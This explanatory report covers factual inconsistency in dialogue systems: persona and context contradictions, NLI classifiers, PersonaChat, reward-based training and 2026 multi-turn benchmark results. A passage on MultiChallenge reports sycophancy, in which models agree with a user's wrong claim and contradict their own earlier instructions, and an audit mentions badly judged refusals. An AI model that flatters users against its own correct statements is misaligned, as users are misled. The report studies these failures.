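# Factual inconsistency in dialogue systems and reinforcement learning for consistent replies

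## What makes a reply inconsistent with its conversation

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation by writing replies, such as a chatbot, a customer-service assistant or a simulated patient for trainee doctors to practise on. Modern systems use neural language models, which write replies word by word. They mostly write well, but they also contradict themselves. A reply can be fluent, polite and on topic and still conflict with something already established in the conversation. Researchers call this factual inconsistency. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program grades the model's replies and the model is trained to produce replies that get high grades.

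*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) gives an example in which a model plays a character described by five short sentences: he hates his job, is 40 years old, sells cars, has a wife who spends all his money, and is planning a divorce. When someone writes "hi, want to be friends?", the model replies that it would love to be friends and adds "i'm 50 years old", which contradicts the character's stated age.

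Taken alone, the reply answers the question, is grammatical and doesn't repeat itself. Mesgar and colleagues call this quality semantic plausibility, and they asked human judges to rate it from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence and lack of repetition. But the reply lacks factual consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the conversation. The reply "Sure, i am 40, i can tell you about myself" is both semantically plausible and factually consistent.

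A reply can sound natural and still contradict the speaker's persona. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a character who drives a 2015 Honda Civic. When someone complains of spending as much to park as to live, the character replies that they have no car and ride a bike, "lol". A filter that checks only for bad grammar or irrelevance would accept this reply. Conversely, a model that answered every message with "I am 40" would never contradict its persona, but it would be a poor conversation partner.

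Factual consistency is also separate from truth about the world. A language model has no age, so "40" is no truer than "50"; it is right only because the persona includes it. The gap gets wider when the context itself is wrong. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for made-up content, imagine a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris. That is true, and it is inconsistent with the conversation. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, have a similar case, with a context that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a reply that gives 1998. (Whether a model should always go along with a false document is another matter.)

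Researchers use inconsistent terminology for these errors. Bang and colleagues call the Paris answer an "intrinsic hallucination" and reserve "extrinsic" for output that doesn't match the model's training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the input and the preceding text, and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. Hajji and colleagues object that under this second pair of terms, any true answer automatically counts as faithful. The objection seems overstated, because the 1998 answer conflicts with its input and is therefore unfaithful by the survey's definition.

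"External" is the most confusing of these terms. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses "external consistency" for agreement with real-world facts, and "internal consistency" for a speaker's agreement with its own earlier statements. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), from the same month, uses "external inconsistency" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean contradicting one's own earlier statements, "regardless of ground truth".

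### What a reply can contradict

A reply's conversational context is everything it can be checked against. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) find in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* that earlier research has mostly checked replies against persona information, the dialogue history or external knowledge.

Persona facts are short sentences about the speaker whom the model plays. The 50-year-old and the cyclist both contradict one.

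A reply can also contradict an earlier turn. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that introduces itself as a stay-at-home mom. When asked how many kids it has, it replies that it has none yet but plans on getting married soon. The reply contradicts the bot's own statement from one turn earlier, not an assigned persona. In a higher-stakes example from Kim and colleagues, a simulated patient denies having any drug allergies and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin.

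A reply can also contradict a document it is supposed to be based on. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) studied systems that receive a passage from Wikipedia and should base their reply on it. One passage described coffee as slightly acidic, but the reply called it "very acidic". Another described Sephora as a French chain of cosmetics stores founded in 1969, but the reply called it an American fashion company founded in 1854. The coffee error is a single adverb, so a checker has to detect small differences in wording.

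These distinctions still apply to large language models. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had models play patients, students and chat partners, and found frequent inconsistencies even after careful prompting that included reminders to stay in role. They measure agreement with the persona prompt separately from agreement with earlier lines, because a simulated student can say something new that the prompt allows and then contradict it ten lines later. For agents, meaning models that call outside programs to look things up, the context also includes what those programs return. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, counts it as inconsistent if the assistant changes a fact it earlier took from a tool.

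Most of these examples need only two sentences, one in the context and one in the reply, but some contradictions involve more. Kim and colleagues interviewed a persona agent that named its spouse, then said that this person had died in October 2004, and later gave June 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. The three statements can't all be true, although any two of them can.

Researchers disagree about how much of a character should count as fact. Kim and colleagues include only what the speaker asserts, such as age, job or home region. They exclude speaking style, because people naturally talk differently in different settings, and personality, because an extrovert may still prefer to stay at home. Abdulhai and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a depressed patient who turns cheerful after a single exchange would be inconsistent. The broader definition matters more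 for a therapy simulator, but the narrower one is easier to check, and this report uses it for factual consistency.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

To turn "does this reply clash with that fact?" into something a program can answer, researchers borrowed a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Contradiction means that the two clash, and neutral covers everything else. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, first applied the idea to persona dialogue, with a purpose-built set of labelled sentence pairs. Some of their pairs:

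| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" | "i like to play chess" | Entailment |
| "my vehicle is older model car" | "i have pets" | Neutral |
| "i have a brother and 3 sisters" | "i have a brother and four sisters" | Contradiction |
| "height is missing from my stature" | "i am 7 foot tall" | Contradiction |

Contradiction has a looser meaning in dialogue than in logic, where two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, as with "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog." Welleck and colleagues count "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" as a contradiction, even though a few people are both, because one persona is unlikely to make both claims. They also count looking forward to a basketball game as contradicting a dislike of sporting events. This suits conversation, because either pair would startle a listener,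 but it makes the label partly a judgement about what people are usually like. Nie and colleagues dropped the three-way choice between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and asked only whether a message contradicts what came before.

A neutral reply is usually acceptable. Song and colleagues write the rule out formally. If P₁, P₂, … Pₙ are the persona facts and Y is the reply, then Y is consistent when

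NLI(Y, Pᵢ) ∈ {entailment, neutral} for every i.

A reply is inconsistent if it contradicts even one fact, however many others it gets right. It can be neutral towards other facts and still pass. "Sure, i am 40" entails one fact about the car salesman and is neutral towards his job, his wife and the divorce. If a reply had to entail every fact, almost none would pass, because even an answer to "hi, want to be friends?" would have to restate the whole persona.

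Song and colleagues accept any reply that meets their rule, but they aim for something stricter: replies that are natural and that entail something in the persona. Mesgar and colleagues told their judges to mark a reply "consistent" only if it contradicted nothing and was relevant to some persona fact, and "neutral" if it contradicted nothing but was about something else. Their percentage of "consistent" replies is therefore lower than the percentage that merely avoid contradiction, so anyone comparing studies needs to know which percentage each one reports.

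Neutral replies are not acceptable in two cases, the first of which is evasion. A speaker who answers every question with "I'd rather not say" contradicts nothing, but Kim and colleagues argue that this makes consistency impossible to measure rather than high. They therefore count how often the speaker gives a substantive answer as well as how often it contradicts itself.

A reply can also be inconsistent with the document supplied to the system. The scoring method of Honovich and colleagues gives a factual claim zero when the document holds no answer for it, just as when the document contradicts it. Opinions and chit-chat, which no encyclopedia could support, are exempt. Invented details are treated differently when a model plays a person described in five sentences. The description leaves out most of that person's life, so the model has to make things up, and inventing a sister in Ohio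 does no harm. But a document is supposed to be the source of the answer, and an invented detail is what the user wanted to avoid.

### The PersonaChat corpus

The 40-year-old car salesman comes from PersonaChat, a collection of written conversations that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group wrote 1,155 personas in sentences of at most 15 words. The personas used in later experiments have four or five facts each. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that the partner could not see, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. The workers wrote 162,064 messages in 10,907 dialogues.

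Mesgar and colleagues describe the dialogues as 6 to 8 turns long. The original paper gives that figure as a minimum for each speaker, and its totals average about 15 messages per dialogue.

Software stopped the workers from pasting persona sentences into the chat, so they tended to reveal the facts indirectly. One worker, whose persona had four children and a love of *Game of Thrones*, opened by saying that the family was just about to watch it. The partner's persona had a love of skiing, an unhappy wife, four trips to Mexico, a hatred of Mexican food, and a taste for Cheetos. Asked about children, the partner wrote "I do not have children at the moment." The persona doesn't mention children, so the reply is neutral and acceptable. But if the same speaker mentioned a daughter five messages later, that would contradict this earlier turn.

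Early work on consistency used PersonaChat largely because it includes written facts about its speakers. Chatbots of the time learned from film subtitles and Twitter, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained on thousands of speakers becomes a kind of average of them, with no stable personality. Such data also gives a checker few facts to compare replies against, since a Twitter user's age, for example, is unknown. In PersonaChat, every speaker has a short list of facts, and speakers are told to get to know each other, so the facts come up in conversation.

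*MoCoRP* (2025) still relates persona sentences to replies in this tradition, and Abdulhai and colleagues modelled their open-ended chat task on the corpus. The setting is easy in some ways, because the characters are described only briefly, the chats last a few minutes, and no document is involved. A model that does well on it can stay consistent with a few simple facts for about fifteen short messages, which is useful but much less than it would need to simulate a patient through an hour of therapy.

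### Training by example and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a language model to data like this, trains the model to imitate human replies. The model receives a persona, the conversation so far, and the reply a human wrote, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in that reply.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by scoring its finished attempts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat observes a state (the temperature) and takes an action (turning the heater on or off). It then gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. At first the policy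 is random and the temperature swings about. Over many trials, the thermostat shifts towards actions that earned more reward.

For dialogue, the state s is the conversational context, and the policy is the language model itself, seen as a set of probabilities over possible replies. The probability of a whole reply r, made of tokens t₁ to t_M, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(r | s) = P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | t₁, s) × … × P(t_M | t₁ … t_M₋₁, s)

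Mesgar and colleagues treat each token as an action, while Lambert treats the complete reply as one. The difference is small in practice because both assign a single reward, R(r, s), to the finished reply. Training aims to maximize the average reward over the contexts in the data and the replies the policy produces for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy has only two answers to "hi, want to be friends?" It gives the 40-year-old reply, which earns a reward of 1, 30% of the time and the 50-year-old reply, which earns −1, 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Training doesn't require anyone to write a model answer. It samples a reply, scores it, and slightly raises the probabilities of its tokens if the score is higher than expected or lowers them if it is lower. Once the policy gives the 40-year-old reply 90% of the time, the average reward is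 0.8.

Reinforcement learning also suits consistency for a technical reason. Supervised training uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in the model would change the score. This doesn't work with a verdict of "contradiction" on a finished sentence, because the model has to choose definite words before the checker can assess them. As Song and colleagues note, reinforcement learning doesn't require the score to be differentiable, so the number alone is enough.

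A dialogue model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning starts. It already writes decent replies, and further training could make them worse. Lambert describes the common precaution, a penalty that grows as the new policy drifts away from the original.

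## Why fluent models contradict what has been said

### A loss that treats all wrong words alike

Supervised fine-tuning makes a dialogue model fluent, but it does much less to keep the model consistent. The reason lies in the quantity that training minimizes, called the loss. For each token of the human's reply, it is

loss = −log P(human's token | context and earlier tokens)

This formula includes only the probability of the human's own token. Suppose the human playing the 40-year-old car salesman wrote "i am 40", and the model gives "40" a probability of 0.3. The loss on that token is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. It is the same whether the model puts the other 0.7 on "forty", so that all its answers are right, or on "50", so that most of them contradict the persona.

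The training update doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it, so "forty" and "50" are lowered equally if they are equally probable. The age is also only one token among many, so a model that gets it wrong in "Sure, i am 40, i can tell you about myself" can still achieve a low average loss by predicting the other words well.

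Supervised training teaches some consistency. If human speakers stick to their personas, a model that copies a speaker's age from the persona will predict their words better than one that guesses. But the training signal is indirect, because the data contains only replies that humans wrote, and nothing in it marks a contradiction as wrong.

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the result in BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot already trained on PersonaChat. They set aside 5,000 dialogues, each with a candidate reply that either followed from the persona or contradicted it, and computed the chatbot's loss on each kind of reply. They describe the gap between the two as relatively small before further training on labelled replies. After the more successful version of that training, the loss on contradictory replies had nearly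 doubled, while the loss on consistent ones had fallen slightly. So a fairly small model can learn the distinction, but imitation had mostly failed to teach it.

The gap is only rough evidence, since the two groups contain different sentences and some sentences are harder to predict than others. The same researchers got stronger evidence from a ranking test. For each of 542 dialogues, BlenderBot 3 ranked 31 possible replies: ten that contradicted the persona, ten that followed from it, ten neutral ones, and the reply that the human actually wrote. It ranked the human's reply first in 26.6% of the dialogues, far more often than chance, and a neutral reply first in only 13.3%. But it ranked a reply that contradicted the persona first in 30.6%, and one that followed from it first in 29.5%. The chatbot was good at finding replies on the persona's topics, but apart from the human's own reply,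 it was no more likely to pick one that agreed with the persona than one that contradicted it.

One of its conversations with a human tester shows the same thing. The persona included "i am a musician" and a father who was a police officer. The chatbot introduced itself as a musician, said it played guitar and piano but not very well, and then claimed to be a professional. When the tester asked why a musician couldn't play well, it used the persona but contradicted it, replying that its parents were police officers, "so I never learned how to play instruments."

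### Unsupported statements in the training dialogues

A model that learns by imitation picks up the habits of the people it imitates. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined three collections of human dialogues in which speakers receive a passage to talk about: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two linguists checked samples of the replies against the passages. In all three collections, more than 60% of the sampled replies contained something the passage didn't support.

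Ordinary conversation about opinions, feelings and personal experiences made up 51% to 62% of the unsupported replies, depending on the collection. The online workers who wrote the dialogues had little reason to stick to the passage, and sometimes ignored it or invented a character for themselves.

Models trained on these dialogues mostly did worse than the humans. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 62% of human replies contained unsupported material, compared with 81.2% of replies from GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2's rate was about 80% on the other two collections. The one clear exception was CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training signals that steer it towards the passage. Only 36% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia contained unsupported material, but 42% were "uncooperative", mostly because they copied chunks of the passage with little regard for what the other speaker had said.

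This evidence bears on contradiction only indirectly, since a remark can be unsupported by the passage without contradicting it. Such data can teach a model that the supplied text is optional, and a model that ignores the text will sometimes contradict it. The percentages also come from small models trained on these particular dialogues, so they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant strays from its sources.

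Dziri and colleagues suggest but do not test several reasons why the models amplified the problem. During training, a model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own, so one bad word can lead to another. They also suspect the random sampling that chatbots use to vary their wording, because it sometimes passes over the most probable reply, which may be the best supported. Sampling looks like a minor factor in current models. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested how well models keep to a requirement over a conversation. Rerunning three of the models with more random sampling changed their scores by at most 2.1 points.

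### Stored knowledge and habits against the context

A model's reply depends on both the conversation and what the model learned in training, and the two can conflict. For example, the training data repeatedly places the 2024 Olympics in Paris, but a single document in the conversation might place them on Mars.

FaithEval, a benchmark that supplies a context with each question, includes a test in which the context contradicts common knowledge and the correct answer is the one the context gives. In results reported in 2025, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any context, but only 47.5% with the contradictory context. CANOE, a training method from the same year, is designed to reduce errors of this kind. GPT-4o was a large and capable model for its time, so size had not removed the problem by then. It is now an old model, however, and its score may not reflect how models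 perform in 2026.

This kind of conflict probably matters more for documents than for persona facts, because training data contains no facts about an invented character, such as a car salesman's age. But training also instils habits that can override a persona. Zhu and Yuan found that models playing a role slip back into a generic assistant's voice even when they can still describe the role. Emotionally charged user messages triggered 71% of the persona failures they inspected. Voice is more a matter of style than fact, but a model that drops its character's voice to comfort someone may well disregard the character's history too.

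Models also contradict themselves by agreeing with the user. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 273 difficult conversations, gives the example of an assistant explaining how to set up an e-reader. The assistant tells the user to connect to Wi-Fi and then register the device. Later the user says that, with the Wi-Fi connected, the only thing left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models tested agreed, contradicting the earlier instruction to register the device. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call this sycophancy and link it to models catering to human preferences. If they are right, training a model to please people can cause contradictions.

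### Distant facts and early mistakes

As a conversation grows, the facts that a reply depends on make up a smaller share of it. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The answer depends on details scattered over several earlier turns, including the rule that the discount applies above $150, the price of the service ($180), and which branch offers it. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long simulated conversations, models followed even a single instruction less accurately as the conversation went on. The decline was much steeper when users added several instructions one after another.

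Zhu and Yuan have evidence that models can violate a user's earlier requirement without having forgotten it. In their test, a user states a lasting requirement, such as a fact to remember, a role to play or a limit on length. The conversation moves on to related requests that never repeat the requirement, and a later reply has to respect it. Whenever one of the seven models failed, they asked it, in a copy of the conversation, to restate the requirement. The models could do so in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion is similar without it, at 27 of 32.

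The average score in this test also stayed about the same with distance, at 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. Facts were the easiest type of requirement by either of the two averages the paper gives for them, 93.7% and 95.4%. Some of the failures have little to do with the conversation. In a follow-up at 50 turns, models could always restate a numerical limit but kept to it only 79.2% of the time, and every failure involved miscounting within the reply. Even so, if a model can usually repeat what it has just violated, a better memory will fix only a minority of these errors.

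A different problem arises when the user reveals information bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks, including programming, school mathematics and summarizing, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. One of the mathematics problems goes like this:

- How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
- He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
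- He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
- He's trying to get to 60 total.
- The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, three hours is a sensible answer. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains a net twelve. A model that has already answered three hours now has to change its answer.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when models received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. The rewording didn't cause the drop, since models given all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original score. The drop came mostly from unreliability, with the same model's best and worst conversations on the same task differing by about 50 points. The problem appeared in conversations of only two turns, and setting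 the sampling randomness to zero did little to reduce it.

Laban and Hayashi trace this to four behaviors. Models answer before they have enough information, rely too much on their earlier answers, give too much weight to the first and last turns, and write long replies that introduce their own assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, which write out their thinking before they answer, lost track of the conversation just as badly as the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later treat as part of the user's request.

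These experiments measure whether the final answer is correct, not whether it contradicts the conversation. A program can fail without contradicting anything the user said. But if the user mentions the melting snow and the model still answers "three hours", it has contradicted the user, and dependence on earlier answers could produce such contradictions.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) tested that mechanism directly. They ran Laban and Hayashi's tasks on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed each finished conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. If the model's earlier replies had been making its final answer worse, the new answer should be better.

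Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the mean score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shorter conversations might be easier, so the researchers also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations used to compare the two versions, the gains were almost identical (0.069 and 0.068). The harm therefore came from the content of the earlier replies, not their length.

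The average effect is small because large gains and losses offset each other. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, erasing the model's replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a great deal when the task was to issue commands to other software, and it hurt in programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its own replies.

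Li and colleagues also erased one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one such edit improved the outcome. But each conversation allowed about six edits, and only one had to help. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the strongest effects, only 71.7% gave the same class of result (better, worse or unchanged) on all three runs, so luck may account for some of the improvements.

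Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a benchmark of long Chinese conversations. Removing the model's own replies reduced errors when users kept revising a value, such as the price of a subscription. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gave a price that the user had since replaced. Its earlier replies had kept the old price in the conversation. But a model's own replies helped it recall minor details that the user had mentioned only once. Deleting all of the assistant's replies would therefore remove some contradictions and cause others.

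A single misreading can persist through a conversation. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, imagine a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." while the assistant records "before 6 p.m." This removes the correct flight from the list, and later questions about price or airline can't restore it. Every flight the assistant proposes will contradict the request. When the traveller rejects one, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which of its earlier conclusions was wrong.

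Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because of a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not because the models are unreliable. They report that a method for closing this gap recovers much of the lost performance. The experiment with erased replies partly supports them, because half of the failed conversations succeeded with the same model and the same user messages, which shows that the model had the ability to succeed. But since the user's words hadn't changed, the obstacle in those cases was what the model itself had written.

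### Contradictions that need an inference

Some contradictions arise from what a remark implies rather than from its wording. A character who mentions "my husband" and later complains about being single has contradicted herself, although she never said "I am married". To avoid this, a model has to infer from the first remark that she is married and keep later remarks consistent with that.

The requests can be just as indirect. In one of the conversations from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies. Several turns later, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home without mentioning the allergy again. By design, the benchmark's final questions never ask for the earlier detail outright. A recipe with almonds would be a good answer to his last message if it were read alone, but it would be dangerous for his girlfriend.

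Recognizing that a user's nut allergy matters to a reply seems to be harder for a language model than checking the reply for nuts. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave a model the whole conversation and asked it to grade a reply, it agreed with human experts only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when they instead asked it a specific question, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts.

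Ye and colleagues describe a case that also requires outside knowledge. A user complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home, suggesting lilies and roses. Lilies are poisonous to cats. A model has to retrieve the cat from a passing remark, connect it to a question about flowers, and know which flowers are toxic. In a task of this kind, Grok 4.5 correctly accounted for the cat and the danger of lilies, but then recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats. It applied the inference to lilies, the flower best known for being toxic to cats, but did not check the others on its list.

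Extra reasoning does help here. Five of the models that Ye and colleagues tested have an optional step of written reasoning before the reply. Turning it on raised their scores for respecting details like the cat by between 13 and 21 points. The effect on keeping track of revised values was much less consistent. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained about 10 points, Hy3 gained less than one, and Kimi K2.5 lost 9.

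### Error rates in 2026 and the effect of size

When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published the *MultiChallenge* benchmark in January 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled 41.4% of the conversations correctly. By April 2026, Muse Spark led Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2%. Models have improved, but it is hard to say exactly how much, because Scale revised 54 of the tasks and changed the grading model between those dates.

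The longer conversations in Hy-MultiTurn, which run from 12 to 76 turns, are harder. Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations in July 2026, and the best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. A reply fails on this measure if it misses a single requirement, and some tasks have more than a hundred. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 77.2%.

Both benchmarks exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed on it, and Ye and colleagues chose their 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for difficulty. Zhu and Yuan didn't select for failure in this way, and most of their models scored above 90%. The three tests don't even agree on which models are best:

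| Model | Scale Labs: correct replies | Ye and colleagues: fully correct replies | Zhu and Yuan: requirement kept and request answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.2% (Pro version) | 35.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 32.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | not listed | 19.5% (with thinking) | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not listed | 17.4% (with thinking) | 96.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is near the top of one list and far behind every other model on another. These numbers also count errors other than contradictions, such as a missed formatting rule, so they don't measure how often a model contradicts its users. Newer models may do better.

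An audit by Ye and colleagues indicates roughly how common such failures are among real complaints. They examined 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, drawn from a pool already filtered for likely problems, and found a serious fault in 1,354. In 643 of these, nearly half, the chatbot lost track of the conversation in a way their benchmark covers, such as dropping an early detail or using an outdated value. The rest were mainly invented facts, technical failures, gaps in expertise and badly judged refusals.

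Larger models seem better at retrieving a detail and seeing that it matters. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that as models have scaled, they have improved most at recalling what the user said and following standing instructions. Gemini 3 Pro got 82% of the recall tasks right, a category that includes the nut allergy. But newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so a comparison within one family is more useful. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.0% on early details like the cat, against 19.2% for the smaller V4 Flash. They scored 41.5% and 27.2%, respectively, on working out what a word like "it" refers to after a long gap.

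Increasing model size has done much less to keep models consistent with their own words. When Laban and Hayashi split a task across several messages, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models they tested, kept 62.5% of its single-message score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, kept 64.5%. Gupta and Siegel found that models still struggle to stay coherent with their earlier replies and to edit earlier versions of a text, a task on which the best score was 57.5%. Smaller models are sometimes better at sticking to a stated requirement. In Zhu and Yuan's test, V4 Flash scored 100% and V4 Pro 96%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.4% and GPT-5.4 94.4%.

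Models have improved somewhat on early mistakes, though size may not be the reason. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, revealing a task in pieces lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.193 points on the 0-to-1 scale and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models when it received the whole task at once, but its score fell more than Luna's when the task came in pieces.

Making a model bigger does not remove the causes that lie in training, because a bigger model trained in the same way still has the same loss and the same dialogues. It may copy a persona's age more accurately, but the loss still penalizes "forty" and "50" equally.

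## Detecting contradictions, for training and for evaluation

Rewarding a model for consistency requires a program that can check whether a reply is consistent. The usual starting point is an NLI classifier, which compares a reply with one fact at a time.

Mesgar and colleagues built theirs from BERT, a language model from 2018 that analyses text rather than writing it. BERT receives the fact and the reply as a single input, with a marker between them, and turns the pair into a long list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into three scores: s_e for entailment, s_c for contradiction and s_n for neutral. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

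P(contradiction) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_e) + e^(s_c) + e^(s_n))

For example, the fact "i'm 40 years old" might be paired with a reply that gives the speaker's age as 50. If the pair scores 0 for entailment, 3 for contradiction and 1 for neutral (invented numbers), the probabilities are about 4%, 84% and 11%, so the label is contradiction. The 84% is also useful for distinguishing a confident label from a doubtful one.

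### Dialogue NLI

A classifier needs labelled pairs to learn from. Welleck and colleagues got theirs from PersonaChat without labelling each pair by hand. Online workers summarized each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Software then attached the same triple to a line of conversation if the speaker's persona included that sentence and the line either contained the object ("dog") or closely resembled the sentence.

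Comparing two triples gives the label for a pair of sentences:

| Label | First sentence | Second sentence | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | "I have a pet dog" | "No, but my dog sometimes does" | Both have the triple (i, have_pet, dog) |
| Neutral | "i love spain so much" | "i think i will retire in a few years" | Liking Spain and wanting to retire are separate facts |
| Contradiction | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" | "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" | One triple has "dislike" and the other "like_activity", both for cooking |

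The entailment label is loose. Having a dog doesn't imply that the dog "sometimes does" anything. The two sentences only share a fact, so a classifier trained on these labels learns to recognize shared facts more than strict logical consequence.

The training set has 310,110 pairs, made up of 100,000 entailments, 100,000 neutral pairs and 110,110 contradictions. About 71% of the contradictions come from swapping one object for another, such as "short" for "tall". Another 10,000 come from replacing a number with a random one.

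These are the accuracies that Welleck and colleagues and Mesgar and colleagues reported, now mainly of historical interest:

| Classifier | Test set | Gold subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the most common label | 34.54% | 34.96% |
| InferSent, trained on image captions instead | 46.36% | 47.03% |
| InferSent, shown only the second sentence | 57.19% | 51.52% |
| InferSent | 85.68% | 89.96% |
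| ESIM | 88.20% | 92.45% |
| BERT | 89.50% | 93.60% |

InferSent condenses each sentence separately before comparing them, while ESIM compares the sentences word by word. The image-caption result shows how badly a general-purpose classifier of that time transferred to conversation. The row below it shows that some labels can be guessed without reading both sentences.

The gold subset is easier than the full test set. Three workers relabelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and the researchers kept the 12,376 pairs where at least two workers agreed with the original label. The quarter they removed probably had some wrong labels and some debatable ones, and a classifier scores better without them.

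### What the accuracy figures hide

About a third of the pairs in Dialogue NLI are contradictions, but contradictions are much rarer in real replies. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 fact–reply pairs, of which 30 are contradictions. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it gives 27 correct warnings and about 49 false ones, so nearly two thirds of its warnings are wrong. These numbers are invented, but a classifier with about 90% accuracy could easily behave this way.

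Mesgar and colleagues found that their classifier labeled replies from their model before reinforcement learning "neutral" 87% of the time, while seven human judges did so only 39% of the time. They suggest that people use common sense to connect a reply to a fact where the classifier finds no relation.

That is probably part of the reason, but the classifier's percentage is also a share of fact–reply pairs, while the judges' is a share of whole replies. If a reply repeats one of a persona's five facts, a judge counts one consistent reply, while the classifier labels one pair as entailment and four as neutral.

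A rough correction for this is possible. The judges called 43.7% of the replies consistent. If each of those replies entailed exactly one of a persona's four or five facts, between 8.7% and 10.9% of the pairs would be entailments. The classifier found 11.1%, so its results roughly agree with the judges' on entailment.

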